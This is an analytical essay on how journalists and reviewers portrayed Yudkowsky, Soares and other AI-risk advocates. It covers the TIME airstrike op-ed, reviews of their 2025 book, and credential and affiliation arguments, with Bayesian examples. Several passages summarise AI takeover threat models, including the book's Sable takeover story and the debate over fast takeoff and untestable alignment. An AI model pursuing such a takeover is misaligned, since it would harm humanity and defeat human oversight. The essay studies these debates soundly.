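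The transcript only weakly supports the reading that the White House was laughing at Yudkowsky, because Doocy had told a deadpan joke and Jean-Pierre's first remark was about how he told it. Doocy had introduced his source as an expert, without hinting that anyone might dispute the word. But he left out the expert's name, the argument and the proposed treaty, so his listeners had only an alarming prediction to react to. The letter Jean-Pierre said she had seen was the pause letter, so she never responded to the op-ed. Doocy's question about self-awareness led further away from the op-ed, because Yudkowsky had written in TIME that none of the danger depends on whether AI is conscious.

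Asher added two mistakes. In The Independent's version, the quotation from the expert includes Doocy's paraphrase about an indefinite pause, and only the last six words come from the op-ed. Asher also has Jean-Pierre saying that the White House had seen "the letter from the institute" when the only institute mentioned up to that point is MIRI, implying that MIRI wrote the letter, which its founder had refused to sign.

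### What five reports kept

Three reports on the op-ed and the two on the briefing differ in how much of the proposal they included and in the information they gave about its author.

| Report | Conditions on the airstrike | How it presented the author | Did it assess the argument? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhaimiya, Business Insider | Kept, in a full quotation | "Researcher and author" with "bombastic" warnings | No |
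| Futurism | Kept in part, without the lines on treaties | "Machine learning researcher" | Barely |
| VICE | Kept in a quotation, but missing from the summary | "AI theorist" who once panicked over a thought experiment | Yes, at length |
| Asher, The Independent | No mention of the airstrike | Unnamed "expert" | No |
| Mediaite | No mention of the airstrike | Unnamed "expert" | No |

Of these reports, Bhaimiya's article quotes Yudkowsky on the airstrike most faithfully, because it gives the whole sentence and mentions the worldwide ban just before it. It reports his argument less accurately. In the op-ed, Yudkowsky predicted that a superhuman AI built without the necessary preparation would probably "not care for us nor for sentient life in general". Business Insider says he explained that AI "does not care for us", in the present tense, as if he were describing ChatGPT. The article quotes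 nobody who had considered whether the prediction was right, though it repeats Sam Altman's remark about Yudkowsky's influence, that he had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else".

Futurism quotes the airstrike sentence but leaves out the earlier ones about multinational agreements and tracking GPUs, so readers reach "a country outside the agreement" without having heard of any agreement. The article also says Yudkowsky wants to shut AI down "by any means necessary", a phrase that isn't in the op-ed, and its URL contains "bomb datacenters". Yet it is the friendliest of the five. It cites a survey in which many experts worried about existential risk, and ends by suggesting that somebody who has devoted his life to the subject may be worth hearing. It also calls him a "machine learning researcher", which implies a technical background he doesn't have.

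VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* is the only one of these articles that argues with Yudkowsky, and the least accurate about what he proposed. According to VICE, he wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries" that kept researching AI, and to limit the "power draw" of computers that train it. He had written about computing power, not electricity, and had not suggested a nuclear threat against anyone. A few paragraphs after this false summary, VICE quotes his actual sentence, including its conditions.

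VICE's main objection is nevertheless serious. The United States and China, the two countries most likely to build such systems, both have nuclear weapons, and if either bombed the other's data centre there would be a war. Yudkowsky's plan assumed that both would be inside the agreement, but he had to persuade them first, and VICE thought it absurd that one superpower could talk another into giving up AI. Its other main objection is weaker. VICE argued that the AI of 2023 had no mind of its own and was nothing like the alien intelligence he feared. But his op-ed is about systems that nobody had built yet, and in it he agrees that existing ones were probably only imitating talk of self-awareness.

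VICE also brought up Roko's Basilisk, a LessWrong user's 2010 idea of a future superintelligence that would torture people who had not helped to create it. Yudkowsky was horrified and banned discussion of it on the site. VICE called this his "previous claim to fame" and presented the op-ed as more of the same. The episode may reflect his temperament, but it isn't evidence of whether a treaty on AI would work or is needed.

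Other outlets fell between these extremes. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication for companies that run data centres, put the airstrike in its headline. It called Yudkowsky a "leading" AI safety researcher who thought people should be prepared to "blow up rogue data centers". The word "rogue" at least implied that the targets would be breaking rules. Fox News called him an "AI expert" and wrote that he believed a "shooting war" might be needed to stop a country that refused to comply, but it also released a full, unedited interview in which listeners could hear him explain himself.

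### Was it a call for violence?

Many people online accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence. He replied on 30 March in a note included in a later copy of the TIME article. He wrote that all law ultimately rests on force, since people who break it may go to jail and may be shot if they try to escape. He said that an effective treaty may likewise lead to sanctions or war. He had mentioned the airstrike because he thought writers who propose a policy should be honest about the harm it could cause, and he invited critics to argue that the harm would be too great. He also distinguished lawful from unlawful force, arguing that most people who say they oppose violence do not mean that they want to abolish the police.

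This is a good answer to the charge that he was encouraging individuals to attack AI companies, but a weaker one to the fear that his policy would start a war, because a missile kills people whether or not a treaty authorises it. It is also doubtful that a strike on a country outside the treaty would be lawful, and he did not settle that by citing the Osirak strike, which the United Nations Security Council condemned.

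In a note on 31 March, he wrote that he had not proposed using nuclear weapons and still supported the taboo against using them first. He meant that governments should destroy a dangerous data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. This is the natural reading of "some risk of nuclear exchange", and it shows that VICE's summary was wrong. But when he quoted his own sentence in the note, he used an ellipsis in place of the clause that ranks preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. VICE's headline bluntly restates that clause, so it is easier to defend than the article under it.

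Other critics shared his fears but expected the op-ed to fail and to make everyone who worked on AI risk less credible to governments and companies. Some effective altruists did not want to show it to newcomers. Others pointed out that it had already appeared in a widely read magazine, and admired him for saying openly what his beliefs implied. One sympathetic reader would have asked for the same treaty but left out the two widely quoted sentences.

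Much of this disagreement is about probabilities. Someone who is nearly certain that superhuman AI would kill everyone can accept a considerable risk of nuclear war to prevent it, since a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Someone who puts the danger at 5 per cent has to weigh how much the treaty would reduce that danger against how much it would raise the risk of war. Reporters could have explained this in two sentences and asked a few AI researchers for their estimates. None of the five did, though VICE came close when it contrasted a hypothetical danger with weapons that already exist.

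Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2026, after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he condemns such attacks and argues that they could not work even in principle. If one company closed, others would buy its chips and hire its researchers, and a superintelligence built in another country would be just as deadly. He argues that preventing this would take a worldwide ban, which only governments could enforce.

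He also complains that opponents misquote him as calling for "bombing datacenters", and says they are lying. He is right that nobody should present those words as a quotation from him. But "bombing" is a reasonable paraphrase of an airstrike, and an editor who needs a short headline will be tempted to use it. Readers who see only the paraphrase don't learn about the treaty or the country that refuses to join it, so the proposal sounds like sabotage.

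### An investor's warning

Two weeks after the op-ed, on 13 April 2023, the Financial Times published an essay by Ian Hogarth called "We must slow down the race to God-like AI". Hogarth, also not a career academic, had co-founded Songkick, a concert listings service, and invested in AI companies including Anthropic. He warned that AI far beyond human abilities could make humanity obsolete or destroy it, and proposed that governments confine work on such systems to a single highly secure facility and ban it everywhere else.

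The newspaper introduced Hogarth as an investor and co-author of the annual "State of AI" report. Readers could check both descriptions and see from them why he might know what the leading companies were doing. They also learned that he had money in the industry, which arguably made his warning more persuasive, because he was asking for limits on companies like those he had backed. The terms "decision theorist" and "widely regarded" in TIME's note on Yudkowsky were harder for an outsider to interpret. In June the British government appointed Hogarth to lead its new taskforce on advanced AI.

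Hogarth's job title explains only part of this. His essay was longer and calmer than Yudkowsky's, and he wanted research to continue under guard, which governments and companies could accept more easily than an indefinite halt. He also did not say what to do about a country that built such a system anyway, a question any ban has to answer. Most of Yudkowsky's trouble came from answering it.

Yudkowsky's lack of credentials had little to do with how his call to halt AI was reported. None of the five reports mentioned his schooling, and all of them presented him as some kind of expert, researcher or theorist, but four made little or no attempt to assess his argument. Bengio and Russell signed the pause letter, yet Reuters still ended up calling it Musk's campaign. In these reports, a celebrity's signature or a sentence about an airstrike mattered more than an author's academic standing.

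## How profiles and book reviews use the authors' lives

The news reports of 2023 left out Yudkowsky's schooling. Profile writers and book reviewers have more room and usually include some details of his life. Often these details only explain how he came to his beliefs, but some writers use them in place of a reason to accept or reject those beliefs.

### Horgan on the self-taught thinker

In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview for a Scientific American blog some years before ChatGPT, the science journalist John Horgan called Yudkowsky a "stubbornly original" theorist of intelligence and noted that he never attended college and "is no one's follower". He then complained of "the arrogance of the autodidact" in Yudkowsky's writings. Horgan linked both the originality and the arrogance to the missing degree, and he seems to have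 enjoyed both, since he counted the arrogance as part of the charm. Neither trait follows from lacking a degree, because many academics are arrogant and many self-taught people only repeat what they have read.

Horgan evidently didn't think education protects people from strange beliefs. His other example of a smart person who believes something preposterous is Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health, who has a doctorate and a medical degree and believes Jesus rose from the dead.

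Later in the interview, Horgan asked why he was wrong to call the Singularity, a predicted runaway growth in machine intelligence, an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy. Yudkowsky answered that Horgan was trying to forecast facts by psychoanalysing people. He said that what matters is what happens once an AI can improve itself. Suppose each improvement makes the AI smart enough to find another k times as large. If k is 1.5, the tenth improvement is about 38 times the size of the first. If k is 0.5, the improvements never add up to twice the first, and the process fizzles out.

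The value of k depends on how algorithms work, and some people would find the idea a comforting escape whatever the value was. Horgan therefore learns almost nothing about k from the fact that some believers are escapists. Flattering biography has the same problem, because Yudkowsky's originality doesn't make k any larger.

### Roose's profile

Kevin Roose profiled Yudkowsky in the New York Times in September 2025, and DT Next reprinted the profile. Yudkowsky, who thinks rational people should care about ideas, not personalities, at first resisted being profiled. He eventually agreed, partly because he hoped that sharing his fears might win people over.

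Roose writes a good deal about Yudkowsky's personality. He calls him "Silicon Valley's version of a doomsday preacher" and continues the religious theme by describing a beard that was once of "rabbinical length" and a movement that some people call a religion. He also mentions Yudkowsky's short schooling, his Harry Potter fan fiction novel of more than 600,000 words, another fan fiction three times as long with a sadomasochistic theme, and the golden top hat that he swapped for a newsboy cap before his book tour. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who knew Yudkowsky as a teenager, recalls that he seemed to think nobody else on the planet was smart enough to create AGI.

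Roose contrasts all this with Yudkowsky's influence. Sam Altman has suggested that Yudkowsky might deserve a Nobel Peace Prize, and DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel through him. Employees of top AI companies often tell Roose, a little sheepishly, that Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction inspired their choice of career, so a history of the industry would have to mention it. Mentioning the hat is harder to justify, though Yudkowsky evidently expected people to judge him by it, since he said he had changed it after "observer feedback".

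Yudkowsky's influence is a good reason to profile him, and Roose doesn't treat it as proof that he is right. Roose writes that alignment is not a lost cause, that he worries less about a machine takeover than about more mundane routes to disaster, and that there is essentially no chance of the treaties Yudkowsky wants. He also put objections to Yudkowsky in person. When he asked about progress in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, Yudkowsky compared the question to asking a physicist whether recent discoveries had changed his mind about rocks falling off cliffs. Roose includes that answer, so readers can judge it. He was also more careful about the airstrikes than most reporters had been in 2023, because he mentioned the international agreements they would enforce.

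Roose only briefly mentions the fact that bears most on Yudkowsky's reliability. He writes that Yudkowsky once predicted "with mathematical precision" how long superhuman AI would take to arrive, and now balks at such exercises. Roose doesn't say what the prediction was, when Yudkowsky made it or whether it has failed. Those details would help readers decide how far to trust Yudkowsky's forecasts more than the mention of his hat does.

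People who already knew Yudkowsky's work liked the profile. The blogger thezvi, in *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*, called it fair and mostly accurate. Kelsey Piper, who reviewed the book for The Argument, saw it as a sympathetic portrait of an eccentric whose odd plans had worked far better than anyone could reasonably have expected.

Two years earlier, Kushner (2023) had used the same material less carefully in a Rolling Stone article, *How A.I. Could Reincarnate Your Dead Grandparents*. Kushner quotes Altman on Yudkowsky's importance and then writes that this makes his predictions sound like those of "a madman or a prophet", which doesn't follow. After Yudkowsky describes tiny diamond bacteria that kill everyone at the same second, Kushner adds that "it should be known" that he writes Harry Potter fan fiction for fun, but doesn't explain why this is relevant. Kushner treats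 the article's optimist, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, in much the same way, reporting that he takes 150 supplements a day and has built a chatbot of his dead father. Kurzweil has honours from three presidents, so journalists' interest in strange habits evidently extends to people with formal recognition.

### What reviewers did with the same facts

Gareth Watkins's New Statesman essay *The guru of the AI apocalypse* (2025) goes furthest in judging the book by Yudkowsky himself. Watkins writes that Yudkowsky is not "a serious person". As evidence, Watkins cites the fan fiction, an autobiography in which Yudkowsky tries hard to seem clever, the burnout that ended Yudkowsky's schooling, and admirers such as Altman. Watkins finds Altman's praise suspicious, though Roose had cited it as a sign of importance. Watkins then turns to the death of Yudkowsky's brother Yehuda in 2004, at 19, and concludes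 that Yudkowsky was never really writing about AI but "about and against death".

That may be a perceptive reading of a writer, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether the book is right, and Watkins admits to having no idea whether AI will one day kill everybody. Fear of death could have led the young Yudkowsky to want a superintelligence that would abolish it and the older one to want a ban, so the theory can't show that either position was a mistake. According to Kushner, Yudkowsky had already lost his faith in benevolent AI by 2003, so the bereavement didn't turn him into a pessimist. Watkins also exaggerates when he suggests that Yudkowsky used to talk of "nuclear strikes on data centres". Yudkowsky's actual proposal in the TIME op-ed was alarming, but it was for an airstrike, and he accepted some risk of nuclear war.

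Stephen Marche ridiculed the text more than the authors' lives in his New York Times review, which the blogger Simanaitis (2025) quotes at length in *A.I. PRIMERS*. Marche wrote that the book "reads like a Scientology manual" and compared reading it to being locked in a room with the most annoying students from college while they try mushrooms. The Scientology comparison partly refers to the book's parables and the codes that send readers to extra notes online, but it also makes the authors sound like cult leaders. Simanaitis enjoyed Marche's prose and decided to skip the book.

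Marche also reported that critics of "A.I. doomerism" fault it for failing to define words like "intelligence" and "superintelligence". According to thezvi, Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, pointed out that the book defines superintelligence on page 4 and intelligence on page 20. Marche attributed the complaint to critics of a mind-set and not to his own reading, but most readers of a book review would have taken it to be about the book.

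Roose had met AI company staff who owed their careers to the Harry Potter novel. James Ball (2025), in *The end is nigh* in the Spectator, instead names among its readers Caroline Ellison, who ran the trading firm behind Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency collapse, and "Ziz", an activist whose followers face accusations of murder. Both reporters may be right about who read it, since a very popular novel will have all sorts of readers, but the readers' conduct does not show whether the 2025 book is correct.

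Ball's other criticisms are better. He writes that the authors don't explain how present systems would lead to one that could kill everyone, and that their treaty could start a nuclear war. He also notes that they often admit to stepping outside their expertise and then make confident recommendations anyway. That is a fair use of their background, because they are asking governments to risk a war and have no training in judging how wars start.

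Transformer's *Book Review* opens by presenting Yudkowsky's life as a Greek tragedy. He set out to build AI, became frightened of it, and helped start the race he feared by interesting its future leaders in the subject. The reviewer then sets his life story aside and criticises the book for "painful prose" and insufficiently justified assumptions, while agreeing with much of its message.

In a footnote to The Argument's review, Piper wrote that she knows and likes Yudkowsky, but that whether the book is right about its core claims doesn't depend on who wrote it. In her view, the authors defend the claims that a superintelligence could destroy humanity, that it would almost surely want something that destroys people as a side effect, and that every existing plan to prevent this will fail. She thought they mostly assumed that nobody can build a superintelligence without long-term goals of its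 own, and that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense.

Piper found the first premise convincing, partly because she is a parent and has seen small children fail to outwit adults. She was unsure whether an AI's goals could be shaped well enough, and thought the authors had not ruled out a machine that simply answers questions very well. Someone could accept her whole analysis and still call for a ban, as she more or less does.

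Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible* (Asterisk), and Jakub Kraus, in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Lawfare, 2025), also judged the argument. David Shariatmadari, the Guardian's nonfiction books editor, mentioned the lack of diplomas and the fan fiction but still recommended the book.

| Review | Schooling or fan fiction? | What the verdict rests on | Reviewer's field |
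|---|---|---|---|
| Shariatmadari, the Guardian | Both | The argument, backed by eminent scientists | Books editor |
| Marche, The New York Times | Neither, in the passages Simanaitis quotes | Prose and undefined terms | Novelist and essayist |
| Watkins, New Statesman | Both | The person | Essayist |
| Ball, the Spectator | Fan fiction | Gaps in the argument, the parables, the treaty | Journalist |
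| Transformer | Neither, but tells his career as a tragedy | Prose and unexplained assumptions | AI journalist |
| Collier, Asterisk | Neither | A missing premise and a failure to update | Magazine editor and self-described rationalist |
| Piper, The Argument | Fan fiction, in a footnote | The premises, one by one | Journalist who knows Yudkowsky |
| Kraus, Lawfare | Neither | Three unanswered questions | AI policy writer |

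Two of the eight reviewers brought up schooling. One recommended the book and the other despised it, so in this small, hand-picked group, mentioning the missing diploma doesn't predict the verdict. The reviewers who know the AI safety debate best paid the least attention to schooling. The eight aren't professional AI researchers themselves, and the better reviews are better because of what the reviewers found in the book.

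Reviewers sometimes make personal remarks even about authors whose expertise they accept. Grace Byron reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book for The Washington Post, and the Las Vegas Review-Journal also ran the review, as *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?* She found the book's instructions vague and its arguments belabored. She allowed that the two are "certainly experts in their field", but thought they sounded like "two aggrieved patriarchs tired of being ignored". In The Atlantic, Adam Becker dismissed their argument but accepted that they are earnest.

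### An objection that needs no biography

Kraus and Collier raised much the same objection, which would be just as strong if two professors had written the book. Engineers normally learn from failure. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI developers won't be able to, because an AI weak enough to test safely is in a different situation from one that could kill everybody. A method that worked on the weak system may fail on the strong one, and then nobody will be left to fix it. They compare trusting such a method to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed its tests on Earth.

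The comparison assumes a wide gap between the last safe system and the first deadly one. Kraus points out that the authors never make clear why they expect such a gap. If abilities grow in small steps, each generation of AI will resemble the one before it, and researchers can use each to test and improve the next. Kraus accepts that abilities could jump suddenly, as they did when humans became much more intelligent than chimpanzees, but considers this far from certain.

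Collier found only two sentences in the book's introduction about a fast takeoff, the sharp rise from subhuman to superhuman ability, and no defence of the idea. She recalls that Yudkowsky once expected AI to go from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein in almost no time, and says it has spent plenty of time in between.

Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of Collier's review that his argument doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. He has a point. Even if AI improves gradually, some system will be the first that could defeat humanity, and tests on earlier systems will not be quite the same as a test on that one. But if it differs only slightly from its predecessors, success with them is fairly good evidence about it. In that case, the book would have shown that there is a danger, but not that disaster is close to certain.

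Kraus also objects that in the book's story of a takeover by an AI called Sable, the AI advances but the rest of the world doesn't change. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, yet its makers do no real safety testing and no country has meaningful AI regulation. Kraus thinks this is unrealistic even now, and the European Union already had its AI Act when the book came out. The story only illustrates the book's argument, so the objection doesn't refute it, but it does make Sable's easy victory less persuasive.

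### Borrowed authority

In the Guardian, Shariatmadari called Yudkowsky and Soares unconventional, then observed that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio give similar warnings. This uses the authority of people with credentials to vouch for people without them. Yudkowsky has done it himself, telling Kushner that everybody used to call him a crackpot, and that doing so was harder now that "the founder of Deep Learning", presumably Hinton, was "saying some of the same things".

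MIRI's introduction to AI risk, *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), cites the 2023 statement on extinction risk and notes that its signatories include the three most cited living scientists in AI: Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever.

This is good evidence that the risk deserves attention. Most readers can't assess the technical case, and a worry shared by those three scientists is very unlikely to be a delusion found only among people who didn't go to college. A reviewer who mentions Yudkowsky's schooling should arguably tell readers this too.

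Hinton's reputation is poor evidence for near-certain doom. Bensinger and colleagues quote Hinton giving a 10 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity within 20 years, and saying in April 2024 that he thought the risk was "more than 50%". Yudkowsky told Roose that he put the risk at 99.5 per cent. An even chance is odds of 1 to 1, while 99.5 per cent is odds of 199 to 1, and nobody can use Hinton's reputation to justify that increase, because he hasn't gone that far himself.

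The figures don't measure quite the same thing. The book's title is conditional, so someone may agree with it and still expect humanity to survive because nobody will build a superintelligence soon. The commentator Matthew Yglesias, quoted by thezvi, took roughly this position. He doubts that superintelligence is imminent but thinks that releasing one with present knowledge would be profoundly dangerous. A reporter who compares Hinton's estimate with Yudkowsky's should say what each was estimating.

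The endorsements on the book's website don't all support its claim that everyone will die. Bengio says only that exploring these possibilities "helps surface critical risks". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's AI centre, says he is sceptical about extinction. Ben Bernanke, a Nobel laureate, is warmer about the book, but his field is economics.

### Which facts about a life matter

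Readers reasonably want to know who is speaking, since few of them can check the book's claims about how companies train AI and they have to take some of them on trust. The authors also invite the question. A reader's review on LessWrong, *if anyone builds it everyone dies another semi outsider*, notes that the book tries to establish its authors as AI alignment researchers from the beginning, and objects that they are not machine learning researchers and don't work on today's leading models. That objection is relevant to their account of how those models behave, but less relevant to their prediction about superintelligence, which nobody has worked on.

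A fact about someone's life is relevant if it affects how much their warning should change a listener's estimate of the danger. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that some danger is real. A careful source would raise the alarm 90 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 10 per cent of the time if it weren't, so their warning should raise the listener's estimate to 50 per cent. If another source were equally likely to warn of a real danger but would also raise the alarm 80 per cent of the time when there was none, their warning should raise the estimate only to about 11 per cent.

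Past predictions help a listener tell these sources apart, because they show how often someone has raised false alarms. This makes Yudkowsky's failed forecast about nanotechnology relevant, along with Collier's charge that he doesn't change his mind. She writes that in 2006 he thought people would design AI by hand and that it would develop alien values while improving itself. Today's systems come out of training that nobody fully understands, and he now gives that as a reason to expect alien values.

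When someone keeps a conclusion after replacing the premises behind it, a listener may well suspect that the conclusion was never based much on evidence. Yudkowsky could answer that there were always several good reasons for his conclusion. Collier grants that Yudkowsky has admitted one large mistake, his long scepticism about neural networks.

Conflicts of interest matter because they give people a reason to sound the alarm, or to keep quiet, whatever the truth. Soares runs an institute that depends on donors who fear AI, while Altman's company depends on customers and investors who don't fear it too much. Cory Doctorow has a related suspicion about the book. According to ICWA's *Who serves whom?*, a review of Doctorow's own book on AI, he thinks apocalyptic warnings conveniently flatter AI products by treating them as powerful enough to end the world. The warnings may well have that effect,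 but it seems an unlikely motive for authors who want governments to stop the companies' main work.

The same standard applies to reviewers. Piper disclosed her friendship with Yudkowsky, and Collier disclosed that she belongs to the rationalist community, so readers can take both ties into account. Lawfare notes that Kraus used to work at the Center for AI Policy.

Some facts about authors are relevant to the policy they propose but not to their prediction. The magazine Arc reports that Yudkowsky and Soares think a safe superintelligence would ultimately be desirable, perhaps after people have re-engineered themselves to be more intelligent, and that they play this down in the book. Their goals are not evidence of whether AI is dangerous, but a voter asked to support a ban might well care whether its proponents want it to be permanent.

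Yudkowsky's schooling is somewhat relevant. It would matter a good deal if he were asking people to take his word for a technical result, but it matters much less once he has published his reasoning and competent people have examined it. His clothes are not evidence about AI risk, since he could just as well own a gold hat if AI were harmless. His fiction rarely matters either, but reviewers can fairly discuss the parables and the Sable story in the 2025 book because they are part of its argument. Yudkowsky told Horgan that he writes fiction to convey experience and nonfiction to convey knowledge. A reviewer may reasonably complain if the parables convey a feeling of doom where the book needs a premise.

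### Coverage in 2026

The press has not settled on a single way to present Yudkowsky and Soares. In December 2025, Anjana Ahuja's *SCIENCE* (2025), a Guardian Weekly round-up of the year's books, called both men "computer scientists", three months after the Guardian's own reviewer had told readers that Yudkowsky never finished high school. The label suits Soares, who has a computer science degree, better than it suits Yudkowsky.

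In October 2026, Fortune and TechSpot reported on Soares's retirement savings. In Fortune's *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, Gioino (2026) wrote that Soares had stopped paying into his American pension account because he thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left. The headline identifies him by Google, an employer he left in 2014. TechSpot's *AI safety expert stops saving for retirement* (2026) traces the story to an interview with Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic.

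This personal detail is more useful than most because a man who gives up his pension contributions probably means what he says and is less likely to be raising the alarm to please donors. His sincerity doesn't make him right, since sincere people have often given away their savings before a doomsday that never came. His forecast is more useful because it has a rough date, so people will be able to check it.

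The documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, puts Yudkowsky on equal terms with the industry's leaders. Apple TV's *The AI Doc* (2026) credits him as "Self" in the same list as Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis. The list gives the title "Dr." to Amodei but not to Hassabis, though both have doctorates.

Critics mostly accepted the documentary's interviewees as authorities. ScreenAnarchy's review, *THE AI DOC* (2026), sorts them into pessimists and optimists. It counts them among the "smartest, deepest thinkers" on AI, except for the chief executives, whom it describes as rich and powerful. In *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, RogerEbert.com's critic writes that the film's AI risk specialists know far more than readers do about what could go wrong. Neither passage explains how the specialists came to know it. The film also has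 admirers in the AI safety world, including thezvi, who calls it brilliant in *Movie Review*.

The film's central life story is that of its director, Roher, who was about to become a father and wanted to know what kind of world his child would grow up in. He introduced the film at the Sundance festival as "the most personal thing I've ever made", according to Silverstein (2026) in *"The AI Doc" Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer*. His story gives viewers a reason to care about the answer without using any expert's childhood as evidence.

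The press still cites children as evidence on both sides. Some of the risk specialists say they don't expect their children to reach high school, while Altman says that he isn't scared and is expecting a baby in March. Silverstein reports that Altman's remark got a laugh that was half a gasp. Having a baby may show that he is confident, though people also have children during wars.

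## Dismissal by affiliation

A writer can also discount a warning by naming the group the speaker belongs to, even when the speaker has technical credentials. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. In September 2026 he resigned from Anthropic and said in a post that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. The post had more than a hundred million views within a day.

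A week later the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, granted that Coxon was "the real thing technically" and seemed sincere. But he called him a "long-time AGI doomer" who had brought his beliefs with him to the companies and had a network of effective altruists to help him publicise them. The point about his earlier beliefs is a fair correction. Many readers thought a programmer had become frightened by what he was building, which would be evidence about what goes on inside the labs. If Coxon was already frightened when he arrived, his fear is weaker evidence about the labs, but that doesn't make him wrong.

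Belonging to a group can count against a speaker for several reasons, which critics tend to conflate. The group may benefit from the claim. Its members may have taken the claim from one another, so ten of them making it is no stronger evidence than one. Or the group may be strange or disreputable. Self-interest and copying can be good reasons to trust a warning less, but the group being strange rarely is.

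### Who gains from the warning

In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published an essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, on the website of his firm, a16z. He borrowed economists' distinction between Baptists and bootleggers, which comes from American Prohibition. Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported it because they profited from selling illegal alcohol. Andreessen thinks some people who seem to warn about AI risk out of conviction actually do so for profit. He writes that AI safety experts, ethicists and risk researchers "are paid to be doomers, and their statements should be processed appropriately".

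A salary is poor evidence of bias, because nearly everyone who studies a danger professionally is paid to do so, including seismologists. It matters more whether someone would lose their income by concluding that the danger is small. That is a real concern about the staff of MIRI, which depends on donors who fear AI, but less of one about a tenured professor. It hardly applies to Coxon, who, according to Goertzel, left two months before his Anthropic equity vested.

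Other critics think the AI companies are the ones who gain. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* quotes Sam Altman calling the transition to superintelligence perhaps the most important, hopeful and scary project in human history, and argues that such talk is part of OpenAI's marketing. Philip Ball's Prospect article about the Coxon affair, *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story imposed by the industry. *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in Andrew Ng's newsletter The Batch, points to incentives to explain why people who know AI well warn of extinction.

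The marketing theory has some force against Altman, who has a product to sell, but not against Yudkowsky and Soares, who want to ban it. Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in astrophysics, reviewed their book for The Atlantic under the title "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying". A useful idiot sincerely serves a cause without understanding it, so a critic can accept that Yudkowsky and Soares are earnest and still fault them for serving the industry's interests. Gary Marcus makes a related charge in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, arguing that people who loudly claimed AGI was close wanted to slow AI down but instead sped it up.

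People who warned about AI may well have helped the companies building it. Yudkowsky helped DeepMind's founders find an investor, and *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, an Axios article (Scribner, 2026), notes that Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. But a warning can help the people it warns against and still be true. In 1939, Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt that a new kind of bomb was possible and that Germany might be working on one. His letter helped to start the American programme that built the bomb, and he was right that it was possible.

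### Whether the witnesses copied one another

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. Its critics say it will help destroy the world. In their reply, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument they can answer. They write that the community "does have a central figure", Yudkowsky, so they answer his book. *Will AI lead us to extinction*, an opinion piece in the Catalan newspaper Ara, also starts with Yudkowsky to explain why AI company leaders are so gloomy about their own work. It traces the story to his teenage enthusiasm for the Extropians, a techno-utopian group of the 1990s.

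If everyone who fears AI got the fear from Yudkowsky, their number is very little evidence that AI is dangerous. Suppose a reader starts with a 10 per cent probability that advanced AI is a serious danger to humanity, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that an informed person is twice as likely to endorse the warning if the danger is real as if it isn't. Each independent endorsement then doubles the odds, so five raise them to 32 to 9, or a probability of about 78 per cent. But if all five people are repeating a single source, the reader should double the odds only once, to 2 to 9, or about 18 per cent.

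Most real cases fall in between. The probability is 31 per cent with two independent endorsers, 47 with three and 64 with four. Informed people who reject the warning count too. If each of them halves the odds, five independent sceptics would lower the reader's probability from 78 per cent back to 10.

A critic who proves that all five copied removes most of the evidence that AI is dangerous but provides none that it is safe. The reader still puts the risk at 18 per cent, slightly higher than before anyone spoke.

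Learning an argument from someone is different from copying their conclusion. A mathematician who checks every line of a colleague's proof adds useful evidence that it is correct, because she would probably have found any mistake, whereas someone who believes the theorem because the colleague is clever adds almost nothing. Philosophers call the second case deference, which means adopting a view because a person judged reliable holds it rather than because one has assessed the reasons. To discount Coxon for copying, a critic would have to show that he deferred, and his years among London rationalists don't show whether he did.

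The first colleague to support Coxon publicly was Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger had worked at MIRI before he joined Anthropic, so his agreement that AI could kill everyone is not fully independent of Yudkowsky, though he is competent to check the argument. His remark about the missing plan doesn't depend on that connection, because he knows about it from his own job.

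### Hinton, Bengio and Russell

The copying argument is less damaging because the eminent scientists who share the worry can't have taken all of it from MIRI. The idea is older than Yudkowsky. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 about machines that pursue a purpose their makers didn't really want, and in 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design ever better machines.

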